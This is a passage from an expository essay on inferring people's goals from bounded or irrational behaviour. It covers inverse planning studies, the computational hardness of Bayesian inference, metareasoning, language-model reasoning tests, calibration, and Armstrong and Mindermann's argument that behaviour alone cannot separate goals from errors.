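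| Task | Goals | SIPS | Baseline | Baseline with hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 3 | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Gems | 3 | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7 s) |
| Block words | 5 | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2 s) |
| Server attacks | 20 | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6 s) |

In the three larger tasks, SIPS was 15 to 180 times faster than the ordinary baseline, roughly in line with the 20 to 150 times that Gordon reports. It was also far more accurate, but this is weaker evidence for its model of people than it seems. The baseline did no better than guessing on gems and server attacks because its calculation had not converged when it reached its limit. With hints, the baseline's Boltzmann model ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did in all four tasks. The accuracy gap therefore mostly reflects how much computation the baseline needs.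 SIPS also had an advantage because the researchers generated the imperfect behaviour with the planner it assumes.

Cases in which someone corrects a mistake give better evidence about the planner. In one gem maze, the person picks up a key, which makes the yellow gem seem likely, and then walks back for a second key that he needs to reach the blue one. Human observers and SIPS both switched to blue. The Boltzmann model with hints still gave yellow a high probability, because it treats walking back as a random slip. Over ten such journeys, SIPS's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model, though only eight people took part. In a test on real behaviour, five people played the gem and block tasks themselves, and SIPS ranked their true goal first 79% and 73% of the time, respectively.

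In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), Alanqary, Lin and colleagues also let the simulated person misremember his goal and make mistakes when acting. In one maze, two doors stand between him and the red gem, and he uses up a key on the first door and can then never reach the gem. Observers recognize at once that he wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann model makes red less likely and yellow more likely, because yellow is now the only gem he can reach without a key. In another example, someone who wants to spell "pear" with blocks spells "paer". People see a misspelling, while the Boltzmann model favours "reap", which takes fewer moves from there.

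The fuller model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the block task. The Boltzmann model did as well or slightly better on fumbled actions in the maze, and also did well on block-stacking mistakes that took only a move or two to undo. It seems to model clumsiness reasonably well but bad planning poorly.

### How long did the person think?

SIPS assumes a distribution of search budgets, whereas Jacob and colleagues estimate the budget for each person or group from behaviour, along with the goal if it is unknown. Many search methods are "anytime" algorithms, which can stop at any moment and give their best answer so far, so a single run can test every budget up to the largest. For example, a search 20 steps deep passes through every smaller depth on the way, and testing all the depths takes no longer than testing the deepest.

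Jacob and colleagues first tested their model on mazes with five exits of different value, using simulated travellers who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The model predicted 44% of the travellers' next moves and inferred almost perfectly how far ahead they looked. A Boltzmann model predicted 20%, but that is a weak baseline, since guessing among four directions would be right about 25% of the time. Jacob and colleagues suggest that their model's remaining errors came entirely from misjudging the values of the exits. If so, it inferred the travellers' lookahead more accurately than their goals.

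The results from real people were less clear. In nearly 47,000 rounds of a game, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The budget here is how many times the speaker reasons about how the listener will interpret the description. When the researchers grouped players by skill, their model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and a Boltzmann model 83.9%. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the Boltzmann model did better, with 83.5% against 82.7%. In chess, where they assumed that everyone wanted to win, their model predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for a model that adjusted how players search instead of how long they search.

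Estimating the budget hardly improved prediction, but it gave a plausible description of the players. The estimated searches were longer for stronger chess players, for games against stronger opponents and for games with more time on the clock. In the colour game, the estimates suggested that the least successful pairs described colours literally, while the more successful ones sometimes allowed for what the listener would think. A Boltzmann model can predict a move about as well, but it doesn't show whether the player was rushed.

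### What the person noticed and remembered

Two studies from 2025 estimate other limits. Banerjee and colleagues call their method attention-aware inverse planning. They tested whether an observer could do without it by assuming that the driver notices everything and has unusual tastes. They gave an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program 100 routes from a simulated driver with a bias to ignore ice. The program knew the real penalties and could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's randomness and patience. Its best explanation still didn't fit. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly used the first one and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers picked this scenario to show that the failure can happen, so we can't tell from it how common such failures are.

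They also tried their method on ten scenes from real traffic recordings, with 215 simulated drivers. Given about 12 minutes of driving by each one, the method recovered which kinds of vehicle that driver tended to notice. They have not yet tested it on human drivers.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates a person who has to look at an object in a side room, remember it, and walk to whichever end of a corridor has the same object. At every step, he may forget what he saw. When the chance of forgetting is 40%, he learns to look several times before leaving the room. When it is 70%, he sets off, forgets, and goes back to check. With no memory at all, he guesses without looking. Each is a sensible way to cope with a bad memory, but an observer who assumed his memory was good would see hesitation or indifference.

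To infer a person's rate of forgetting, Zhu and colleagues' program keeps a set of candidate rates and, for each rate, a set of guesses about what the person remembers at that moment. After 45 steps its average error had fallen by 90%, and after 100 steps it was about 0.009, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some rates were hard to tell apart at first. When the true rate was 0.4, for example, the program took a while to distinguish it from 0.6. The researchers then trained an assistant to use these estimates. It mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful which way to go.

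In both studies, the program was given the simulated person's goal and the kind of limit he had, and it inferred only how strong the limit was. Observers of real people seldom know the goal or the kind of limit. Banerjee and colleagues suggest inferring rewards and attention together as a next step.

### When mistakes reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person's goals are often easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, as long as the observer knows what kind of irrationality to expect.

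One of their examples is a small grid with a large prize, a small prize and a dangerous hole. A rational person walks around the hole to the large prize whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing to him, so a machine can't tell from his route how much he values the small prize. A short-sighted person goes for the small prize only if it is worth something to him, so his route does show whether he values it. In the two-star example, by contrast, the short-sighted traveller went to blue whichever star she liked, which hid her preference. A machine can infer goals more easily when people with different goals behave differently, and irrationality can make their behaviour more or less alike.

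Random errors can also reveal how much more a person values one option than another. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals only which one he prefers. If he follows a Boltzmann model with a known β of 1 and picks the better option 73% of the time, he also reveals that it is worth 1 unit more to him than the other.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control, in small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions. For every kind except one based on prospect theory, an observer with enough data could infer the reward function better from an agent with some degree of that irrationality than from a perfectly rational one. They found the same in a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions. When the driver planned 7 steps ahead, the observer gave the true reward function a typical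 probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. When the driver planned only 3 steps ahead, the probability was about 50%. The short-sighted driver either merged between two cars or left the road to overtake, depending on how much he cared about speed, while the more far-sighted one always merged.

The benefit can disappear if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues used a Boltzmann model for people with other kinds of irrationality, the inferences were sometimes worse than the prior, so the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour. A model with the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength often still did better than the Boltzmann model. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness gave better inferences than assuming random noise. The study used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the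 inferences against it.

### Where more computation helps

A machine with more computing power can consider more candidate goals. In the two-star example, suppose the observer who assumes full lookahead adds a third candidate, that the traveller values both stars at 10, and gives all three the same prior. After one trip to blue, the probability that she prefers blue is about 48%, compared with 89% without the third candidate, and the probability that she likes both equally is 47%. SIPS chose among at most 20 goals, from lists that the researchers supplied, and they note that the goals people pursue are endless. Extra speed lets a machine check a longer list, but the list still has to include the right goal. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) finds that when people act together, a model has to represent their relationship explicitly to explain how observers infer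 goals and costs, and standard tests usually leave relationships out.

More computation also allows deeper and more detailed simulation. Mansinghka's remark implies that a machine should be able to plan about as far ahead as the person it is watching, so depth matters most when that person is an expert. To warn the person that a plan will fail, the machine may have to look further ahead than they did. Detail can matter as much as depth. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) describes an observer that reduces a scene to simple facts, such as whether two things are touching. It does well when agents head for different objects, but it is less accurate than a full physical simulation when the answer depends on whether an agent is strong enough to push something or whether two agents are helping or hindering each other.

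Finally, a faster machine can use more particles. Zhu and colleagues needed particles because the computation required for an exact answer grows faster than exponentially with the number of steps. SIPS used 10 particles per goal, and Alanqary and colleagues used 100. Particles can take very little computing time to generate if a neural network does most of the computation in advance. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026), a trained network draws 1,000 samples of an opponent's intentions in about 7 milliseconds.

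The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of particles. If the second observer of the two stars drew 100 independent samples from the posterior, the estimate of 0.36 would typically be off by about 0.05, and with 10,000 samples by about 0.005. The first observer's estimate would also become more precise, but it would settle on 0.11.

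## Probability estimates when computation is limited

Bayes' rule defines an exact posterior, but calculating it can take more computation than any machine has. When a machine gives an 80% probability that someone wants noodles, the figure is usually an estimate of the exact posterior, and it can be wrong even if the machine's model of the person is right.

Suppose the machine describes her with 30 yes-or-no variables, such as whether she likes noodles, whether she is in a hurry and whether she knows that the noodle shop has closed. The variables have 2³⁰ joint states, about a billion. To apply Bayes' rule directly, the machine has to do a small calculation for each state and add the results. An ordinary computer can do this for a billion states, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer a billion times faster could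 handle only about 30 more variables in the same time.

### The hardness of Bayesian inference

Researchers usually write a model like this as a Bayesian network, which has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences and a table of probabilities for each variable. If each of 300 yes-or-no variables is directly influenced by two others, the tables contain only about 1,200 numbers, so an algorithm might seem able to avoid listing all the states.

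In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. An algorithm that always did it quickly could also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Inference is hard essentially because a network can encode a logic puzzle, according to *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013). *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) gives an example with four three-valued variables and four rules about which values can go together. The variables take their values at random, and a final variable is true only if all the rules hold. Three of the 81 combinations obey the rules, so the probability that the final variable is true is 3/81, or about 4%. Determining whether such a probability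 is above zero requires determining whether the puzzle has a solution.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate answers are hard to guarantee too. A textbook section, *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, notes that it is NP-hard even to estimate a posterior probability with an error of less than 0.5. A machine that answered 50% every time would never be off by more than 0.5. If NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, as most computer scientists believe, then no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on every network.

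To see why, take a puzzle with yes-or-no variables and estimate the probability that the first one is "yes", given that all the rules hold. Suppose the estimate's error is below 0.5. If every solution has "yes" for that variable, the true probability is 1, so the estimate must be above 0.5. If every solution has "no", the estimate must be below 0.5. If there are solutions of both kinds, either value can be part of a solution. So if the puzzle has a solution, we can find one by choosing "yes" when the estimate is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise, then repeating this for each remaining variable with the earlier choices fixed.

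Choosing the best action can be computationally hard even for a machine that doesn't have to report a probability. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers a decision maker who knows how a process generates signals but has to work out what a particular signal means, like an investor reading a company's accounts. Under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient method always picks the best action unless one action is best whatever the truth is. This holds even when only two signals are possible. If an efficient method has to do well after every signal, it can't guarantee even a slight improvement over ignoring the signal and always taking the same action.

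All these results concern the worst case. Any algorithm will be slow on some structures, but inference in specific structures can still be tractable (Chandrasekaran 2012, *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*). If 300 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each directly influences only the next, an algorithm can work along the chain with about 1,200 multiplications. More generally, the time grows in proportion to the size of the network but exponentially with its treewidth, roughly the number of variables an algorithm has to consider together. For 300 yes-or-no variables, a treewidth of 10 means about 600,000 steps, and a treewidth of 100 means about 8 × 10³².

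Randomness can also make inference easier. In 1997, Dagum and Luby found an efficient sampling algorithm for networks without extreme probabilities. Huggins explains that a network needs probabilities close to 0 and 1 to encode a logic puzzle, so efficient inference is easier to guarantee when the variables are really random. A Boltzmann model with a small β avoids such extremes, whereas a nearly perfect planner's choices are close to certain. An erratic person may therefore take less computation to interpret than a very consistent one, although her behaviour may contain less information.

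In inverse planning, finding the most probable combination of goals is hard in general when people pursue many goals at once, though it becomes tractable if one combination is very probable. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that listing every possible goal in a realistic setting would also make inference intractable.

### Estimating a probability from samples

A machine that can't add up all the states can draw some at random. It simulates people who fit the behaviour it has seen, and the share who want noodles is its estimate. If the true posterior is *p* and the machine draws *n* independent samples, the typical error is

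√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The number of variables doesn't appear in this formula, which is why sampling is useful. But estimating the probability of a rare event takes many samples. If an event has a probability of 0.01, there is a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance that it appears in none of 100 samples, and the machine then estimates its probability as zero. To reduce the typical error to 10% of the true probability *p*, the machine needs (1 − *p*)/(0.01*p*) samples.

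| True probability | Samples for a typical error of 10% of it |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.0001 | 999,900 |

A faster machine can draw more samples, but finding ones that fit the observed behaviour can take a lot of computation. Suppose the machine has watched someone make 30 choices, and a randomly simulated person would make each of them half the time. Only about one simulated person in a billion would make all 30. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) describes how this kind of simulation fails when probabilities are close to zero. Even determining whether a finite number of samples would be enough is NP-hard, because no finite number is enough for an event with a probability of exactly zero. Particle methods such as SIPS waste less computation because they reweight their samples after each action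 instead of waiting for a complete match.

### Human judgments as a few samples

People often infer very quickly what others are doing. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij contrast this speed with the results showing that such inference is computationally hard. People may manage it by taking very few samples and accepting the errors. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue that this can be the best strategy when samples take time.

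Suppose one of two options is right with a probability of 80%. Someone who always picks the more probable option is right 80% of the time. Someone who draws a single sample from these probabilities and chooses that option picks the more probable one only 80% of the time, so he is right 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. With a majority vote of three samples he is right 74% of the time, and with five about 77%. If each sample takes a second and the rest of the decision takes ten, he makes 3.7 correct decisions a minute with one sample and 3.4 with three. Three samples produce more correct decisions a minute than one only when the rest of the decision takes more than about 23 seconds.

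Some direct evidence suggests that guesses behave like samples. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and waiting three weeks before the second guess increased the benefit. If people had used everything they knew the first time, a second guess should not have helped.

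Evidence from groups is harder to interpret. Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum found that people's predictions of everyday quantities, such as how long someone will live, were close to those of an ideal Bayesian. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei replied that these results were averages over many people. In their simple heuristic model, each individual has access only to a sample of past cases. The average of many predictions can seem well informed even if no individual is, so a machine that predicts the average person accurately may still have the wrong model of any one person.

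The Bayesian sampler, which Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2020, extends the idea to the probabilities that people report. A person imagines *N* cases, and the event occurs in *k* of them. Knowing that the sample is small, the person moves the estimate towards 50% and reports

(*k* + *b*)/(*N* + 2*b*),

where *b* sets the size of the adjustment. With *N* = 5 and *b* = 1, someone who imagines no cases of rain reports 1/7, or 14%, and someone who imagines rain every time reports 86%.

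The theory predicts that people will break some laws of probability and obey others. The probability of rain should equal the probability of rain with wind plus the probability of rain without wind. With these values of *N* and *b*, the adjustment shrinks each average estimate and then adds 1/7, so the two parts add up to about 14 percentage points more than the whole. By contrast, the probabilities of rain and of wind should add up to the same total as the probabilities of "rain and wind" and "rain or wind". Each side has two estimates, so the adjustments cancel. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had already found this pattern when they asked people about the weather. Their explanation was that people count remembered cases and sometimes misread one. Both theories fit the averages equally well, so the averages can't show which explanation is right.

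Very small samples are dangerous when a rare outcome matters a great deal. If a fatal crash has a probability of 0.01, five samples will not include one about 95% of the time. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that availability bias partly compensates for this, because a person with little time benefits from thinking of extreme outcomes more often than they occur.

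An observer who doesn't account for sampling can mistake its effects for a weak preference. Someone who decides from one sample and picks the more probable of two options 80% of the time will do so whether a dollar or his house is at stake. An observer using a Boltzmann model with β = 1 would conclude in both cases that he valued that option only about 1.4 units more than the other.

### Not knowing what one's beliefs imply

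Even a person who had drawn endless samples would fall short of probability theory's ideal reasoner, who knows every logical consequence of his beliefs. The ideal reasoner gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, including those that nobody has proved. The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to establish the theory of personal probability, noted that someone asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than he could win.

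In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage had dealt with another impossible demand, that a person consider everything that might ever happen before making any decision. He thought people have to confine each decision to a "small world". In his example, a man making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl. The sixth may be rotten, and he can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. He considers only whether the egg is good, and not everything else that might happen in his life. Savage could give no general rule for choosing a small world and thought it took judgment and experience. The 30 variables in the noodle example are also a small world. A bigger computer could handle more variables, but its probabilities would still depend on what its designers had left out.

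The philosopher Ian Hacking relaxed the demand for logical knowledge in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). For Hacking, something is possible for a person as long as he doesn't know it to be false, even if it contradicts other things he knows. Someone may know that *A* is true and that *A* implies *B* without having inferred *B*, so for him *B* might still be false. Similarly, he can reasonably give each candidate for the remote digit of π a probability of 10%. But when he does the calculation, his probabilities change although he has observed nothing new, and the usual rule for updating on evidence doesn't cover this change.

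The statistician I. J. Good accepted that probability estimates normally change with further thought, even without new evidence. A chess player's estimate of his winning chances, for example, shifts as he analyses a position. Good distinguished Type I rationality, which maximizes expected utility while ignoring the time and effort of thinking, from Type II rationality, which takes them into account. Under Type II rationality, it can be rational not to calculate a digit of π. Resource rationality applies much the same idea to the mind's strategies.

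*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, proposes a standard for how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Neither Hacking nor Good provided one. The paper treats each probability as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner sets new prices every day, and traders buy and sell using strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

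If the reasoner kept giving too low a probability to some recognizable class of theorems, a trader could profit forever by betting on them. A logical inductor therefore learns to give high probabilities to the theorems in any sequence that a fast program can generate, often long before it can prove them. Its probabilities converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If the remote decimal digits of π look random to every fast trader, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

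These guarantees hold only in the long run. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could give absurd answers for the first trillion days. Garrabrant and colleagues supplied an algorithm that meets their criterion, which proves that a computable machine can reason sensibly about what it hasn't yet worked out. But the algorithm has to simulate more and more traders and is far too slow to use.

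### When another second of thought is worth it

A machine that accounts for the time it spends computing has to decide when to stop. *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, sets out a method that defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the machine's action minus the loss caused by the delay.

Suppose a household robot is 70% sure that someone wants tea and 30% sure that she wants coffee. The right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, so making tea now is worth 7 on average. Another second of computation would change the probability of tea to either 90% or 50%, with equal chances. At 90% the robot would make tea, which is worth 9 on average, and at 50% either drink is worth 5. The overall average is still 7, so the extra second is worthless, even though it is sure to change the robot's estimate. If the extra second would instead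 change the probability to 95% or 45%, the robot would switch to coffee at 45%. The average would then be (9.5 + 5.5)/2 = 7.5, and the computation would be worthwhile if the loss from waiting were less than 0.5.

To decide whether more computation is worthwhile, a robot has to predict what that computation will do, and the prediction also takes computation. Deciding whether to make the prediction takes still more, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald avoided this regress by approximation, for example by assuming that the robot will act after just one more step of computation.

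That assumption can make the machine stop too soon. In the earlier case, one second leaves the robot at 90% or 50%. If a further second would make it certain whenever it is at 50%, a robot that considers only one step still calculates no benefit from the first second. A robot that plans for both steps has an expected payoff of 9 half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 9.5. It needs 1.5 seconds on average, so if each second reduces the payoff by 1, it gains 9.5 − 1.5 − 7 = 1 over acting immediately, which has an expected payoff of 7.

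### Does extended reasoning improve language models' estimates?

Language models can spend more computation on a question by writing out long reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured whether this helps them gather evidence, interpret it, or both. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three do so half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, during which some buttons may be unavailable, and then names the biased one.

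The ideal player uses Bayes' rule. Each button starts at 25%. If button A shows red once, its probability rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%, and a second red raises it to 52%. If the first press shows green, A falls to 6%. The best strategy is always to press the most probable button available and to name the most probable one at the end. This strategy wins 67.8% of games, while people won about 61%.

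The researchers separated two kinds of loss by calculating how often an ideal reasoner would have won with the evidence from a player's actual presses. Any shortfall from 67.8% came from gathering poor evidence, and the rest of the player's loss came from misinterpreting it.

| | Points lost in gathering evidence | Points lost in interpreting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Language models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

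Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from misinterpretation by 10.9 points and the loss from poor evidence by only 3.0. The difference remained when games with invalid button presses were excluded. Too little reasoning about which button to press does not explain it either, since one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, wrote more reasoning when choosing a button than when giving its final answer. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, one of the eight tested, so the size of the gap may have changed. An observer of the traveller and her two stars would need both to gather good evidence and to interpret it correctly, and the test measures these abilities separately, while an overall score would combine them.

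In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested only inference. They gave language models a table of trials with 3 to 16 yes-or-no variables and asked which two determined the outcome under a stated logical rule. DeepSeek R1, trained to reason at length, was almost always right. On problems where the outcome depended on whether the two variables matched, DeepSeek V3, which writes shorter reasoning, became less accurate as variables were added. When V3 had to answer without reasoning, its accuracy soon fell to chance or below.

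The reasoning models also wrote more when there were more variables or trials. They tended to test one pair after another when there were few variables, but more often used each trial to eliminate pairs as the number grew. Hu and colleagues regard this as evidence that resource rationality emerges without an explicit reward for saving effort. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on accuracy, because a program that always worked until it had finished would also write more on longer problems, without weighing the benefit of another step against the computation it required.

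Models can also fail to draw conclusions that follow from their own beliefs, as Hacking's reasoner does. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) describes a test of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models were told that one of two people was a doctor and the other a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. Both models almost always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which implies that the surgeon is certainly the doctor. When Claude was asked for that estimate first, it put the probability that the surgeon was the doctor at 100% in all 210 sessions. When the question about nurses came last, its median estimate of that probability was 95%.

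### Calibration

One way to check a machine's probabilities is to compare them with what happens. A machine is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability. The check needs many predictions. With 100 predictions at 70%, the typical sampling error is 4.6 percentage points, so an observed rate of 75% would be consistent with good calibration.

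Calibrated probabilities may still provide very little information about individuals. If 30% of diners order noodles, a machine that gives every diner a probability of 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between diners. Errors in different groups can also cancel out. Suppose the machine gives a probability of 70% to each of 100 customers, half of them regulars who order noodles 90% of the time and half newcomers who order them 50% of the time. The estimate matches the overall rate for the group, but it is 20 points too low for the regulars and 20 points too high for the newcomers.

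Showing that a machine is calibrated on one question also doesn't show that it is calibrated on another. Records of what people ordered can be used to check a machine's predictions of their orders, but they don't show who wanted something else and gave in to temptation or didn't know it was available. Researchers can check probabilities about goals only in cases where they already know the goal, such as simulated people or players told what to aim for, and a machine calibrated on those cases may not be calibrated on anyone else.

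## Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from errors

Suppose a machine could correctly predict what a person would do in every situation, so that observing her further would add no information. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even this machine could not work out what she wants. Her behaviour comes from a planner and a reward function together, and the machine observes only the joint result. Similarly, knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 does not determine which numbers they are, because they could be 3 and 4 or 2 and 6.

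### Several explanations for the same choice

If someone always chooses tea over coffee, at least three pairs of a reward function and a planner can explain her behaviour.

| Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses | What she drinks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | Takes what she values most | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Takes what she values least | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever she values | Tea |

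Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour does not rule out any reward function. For example, Lee Sedol's games are equally consistent with his wanting to win and sometimes making mistakes, and with his always wanting to lose and being very bad at losing.

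The Boltzmann model excludes the second row of the table by assumption. In a single choice, the probabilities depend on β multiplied by the value of each option, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers don't let β go below zero, which assumes that people are more likely to choose options they value more. This assumption is sensible, but researchers could not have derived it from the choices alone.

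Watching the traveller in new circumstances doesn't separate her goals from her errors either. Moving the orange star closer helped the second observer in the maze example only because he assumed that the traveller goes for the stars she likes. A traveller with the opposite tastes who always does what she likes least would make the same trips in every maze. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. For example, doubling every reward does not change which options are better.

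A machine that doesn't know a person's reward function can serve her badly. Suppose it has to press one of two buttons for her, and knows that one gives her a reward of 1 and the other −1, but not which is which. Pressing the wrong one leaves her 2 worse off than the right one would have. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that generalizes this. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

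### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle does not eliminate the planners in the second and third rows, even though those planners look contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

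1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes very little code. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. Anyone who has the behaviour can build useless pairs from it, again with very little code. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.
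3. The useless pairs are therefore about as short as any pair that fits the behaviour can be.

Suppose the shortest program for the behaviour has 1,000,000 bits, applying a planner to a reward function takes 100 bits, and building a useless planner-reward pair from the behaviour program takes 200 more. Any pair that fits the behaviour then has at least 999,900 bits, and the useless ones have at most 1,000,200.

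A similar argument applies to the planner and reward function that people would consider correct. Reversing both takes only a few more bits, as in the second row of the table, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

These proofs assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is written as "0" and every other pair is enormously long. There is no settled definition of a reasonable language. But a language chosen because it makes the right answer short would already contain that answer, so this exception doesn't help a machine that hasn't found it.

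They also conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the useless ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation and explain, for example, why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions that people disagree about. In one study, people differed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

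The conjecture may be wrong. If people do have goals and plan imperfectly to reach them, the shortest program for their behaviour might represent those goals and that planning. The correct pair would then be roughly as short as the useless ones, but length still would not distinguish it from the others, including the reversed pair.

Counting computing time as part of complexity makes little difference. The second useless pair looks slow, because its planner has to recompute the person's choice for every available action. But the planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as any program for the behaviour, so a penalty for slowness does not remove it.

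### What unlimited computation leaves open

Christiano had made a less formal version of the argument in a 2015 essay, "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". In the easy version of the problem, the machine has unlimited computation and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

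Christiano argues that if a machine is meant to outperform a human expert, the model of errors "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". A machine that only has to match the expert can imitate her, but to do better it has to know which parts of her behaviour to leave out. The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces her mistakes along with everything else. A machine therefore can't learn which parts are mistakes just by fitting the data better.

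A strong Go program can identify a player's mistakes by checking which moves reduce the player's chances of winning. Nobody has a comparable test for decisions about designing a city or running a company, which are Christiano's examples.

He accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of errors is good enough. Driving from one place to another is one such domain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips and a model with 360 million parameters to infer what travellers want from a route. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

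Christiano allows that a better science of the mind could provide the missing model of errors, but thinks it more likely to show that the question of what the brain is optimizing was not well defined. Evolution shaped human decisions, so the most principled answer may be reproductive success, which is not what anyone hoped to learn about a person's goals.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether looking inside the planner would help. In their example, Alice holds a full house, a very strong hand, in a poker game against Bob. Bob is extremely unlikely to have the only hand that beats it, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that she will lose. The two reward functions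 are exact opposites for this hand.

An observer who could read Alice's mind like a computer program might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But he would first have to know which part of the program represents the cards and which represents Bob. Activity in a human brain isn't labelled, so he would have to work out what it represents. He could also watch what Alice does when she already knows Bob's hand. People would normally settle the matter this way, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that doing so already involves many assumptions about her.

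Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for a belief about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that nobody could infer from observation alone. Their theorem about inferring goals from behaviour applies to people as much as to machines, yet people make confident judgements about each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

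The result still matters if a machine makes only the uncontroversial assumptions, such as that people do not systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. Those assumptions exclude absurd explanations of behaviour but leave the ones that people argue about. A daily smoker, for example, may be doing what he likes best or giving in to temptation, and a machine needs a stronger assumption to choose between these explanations.

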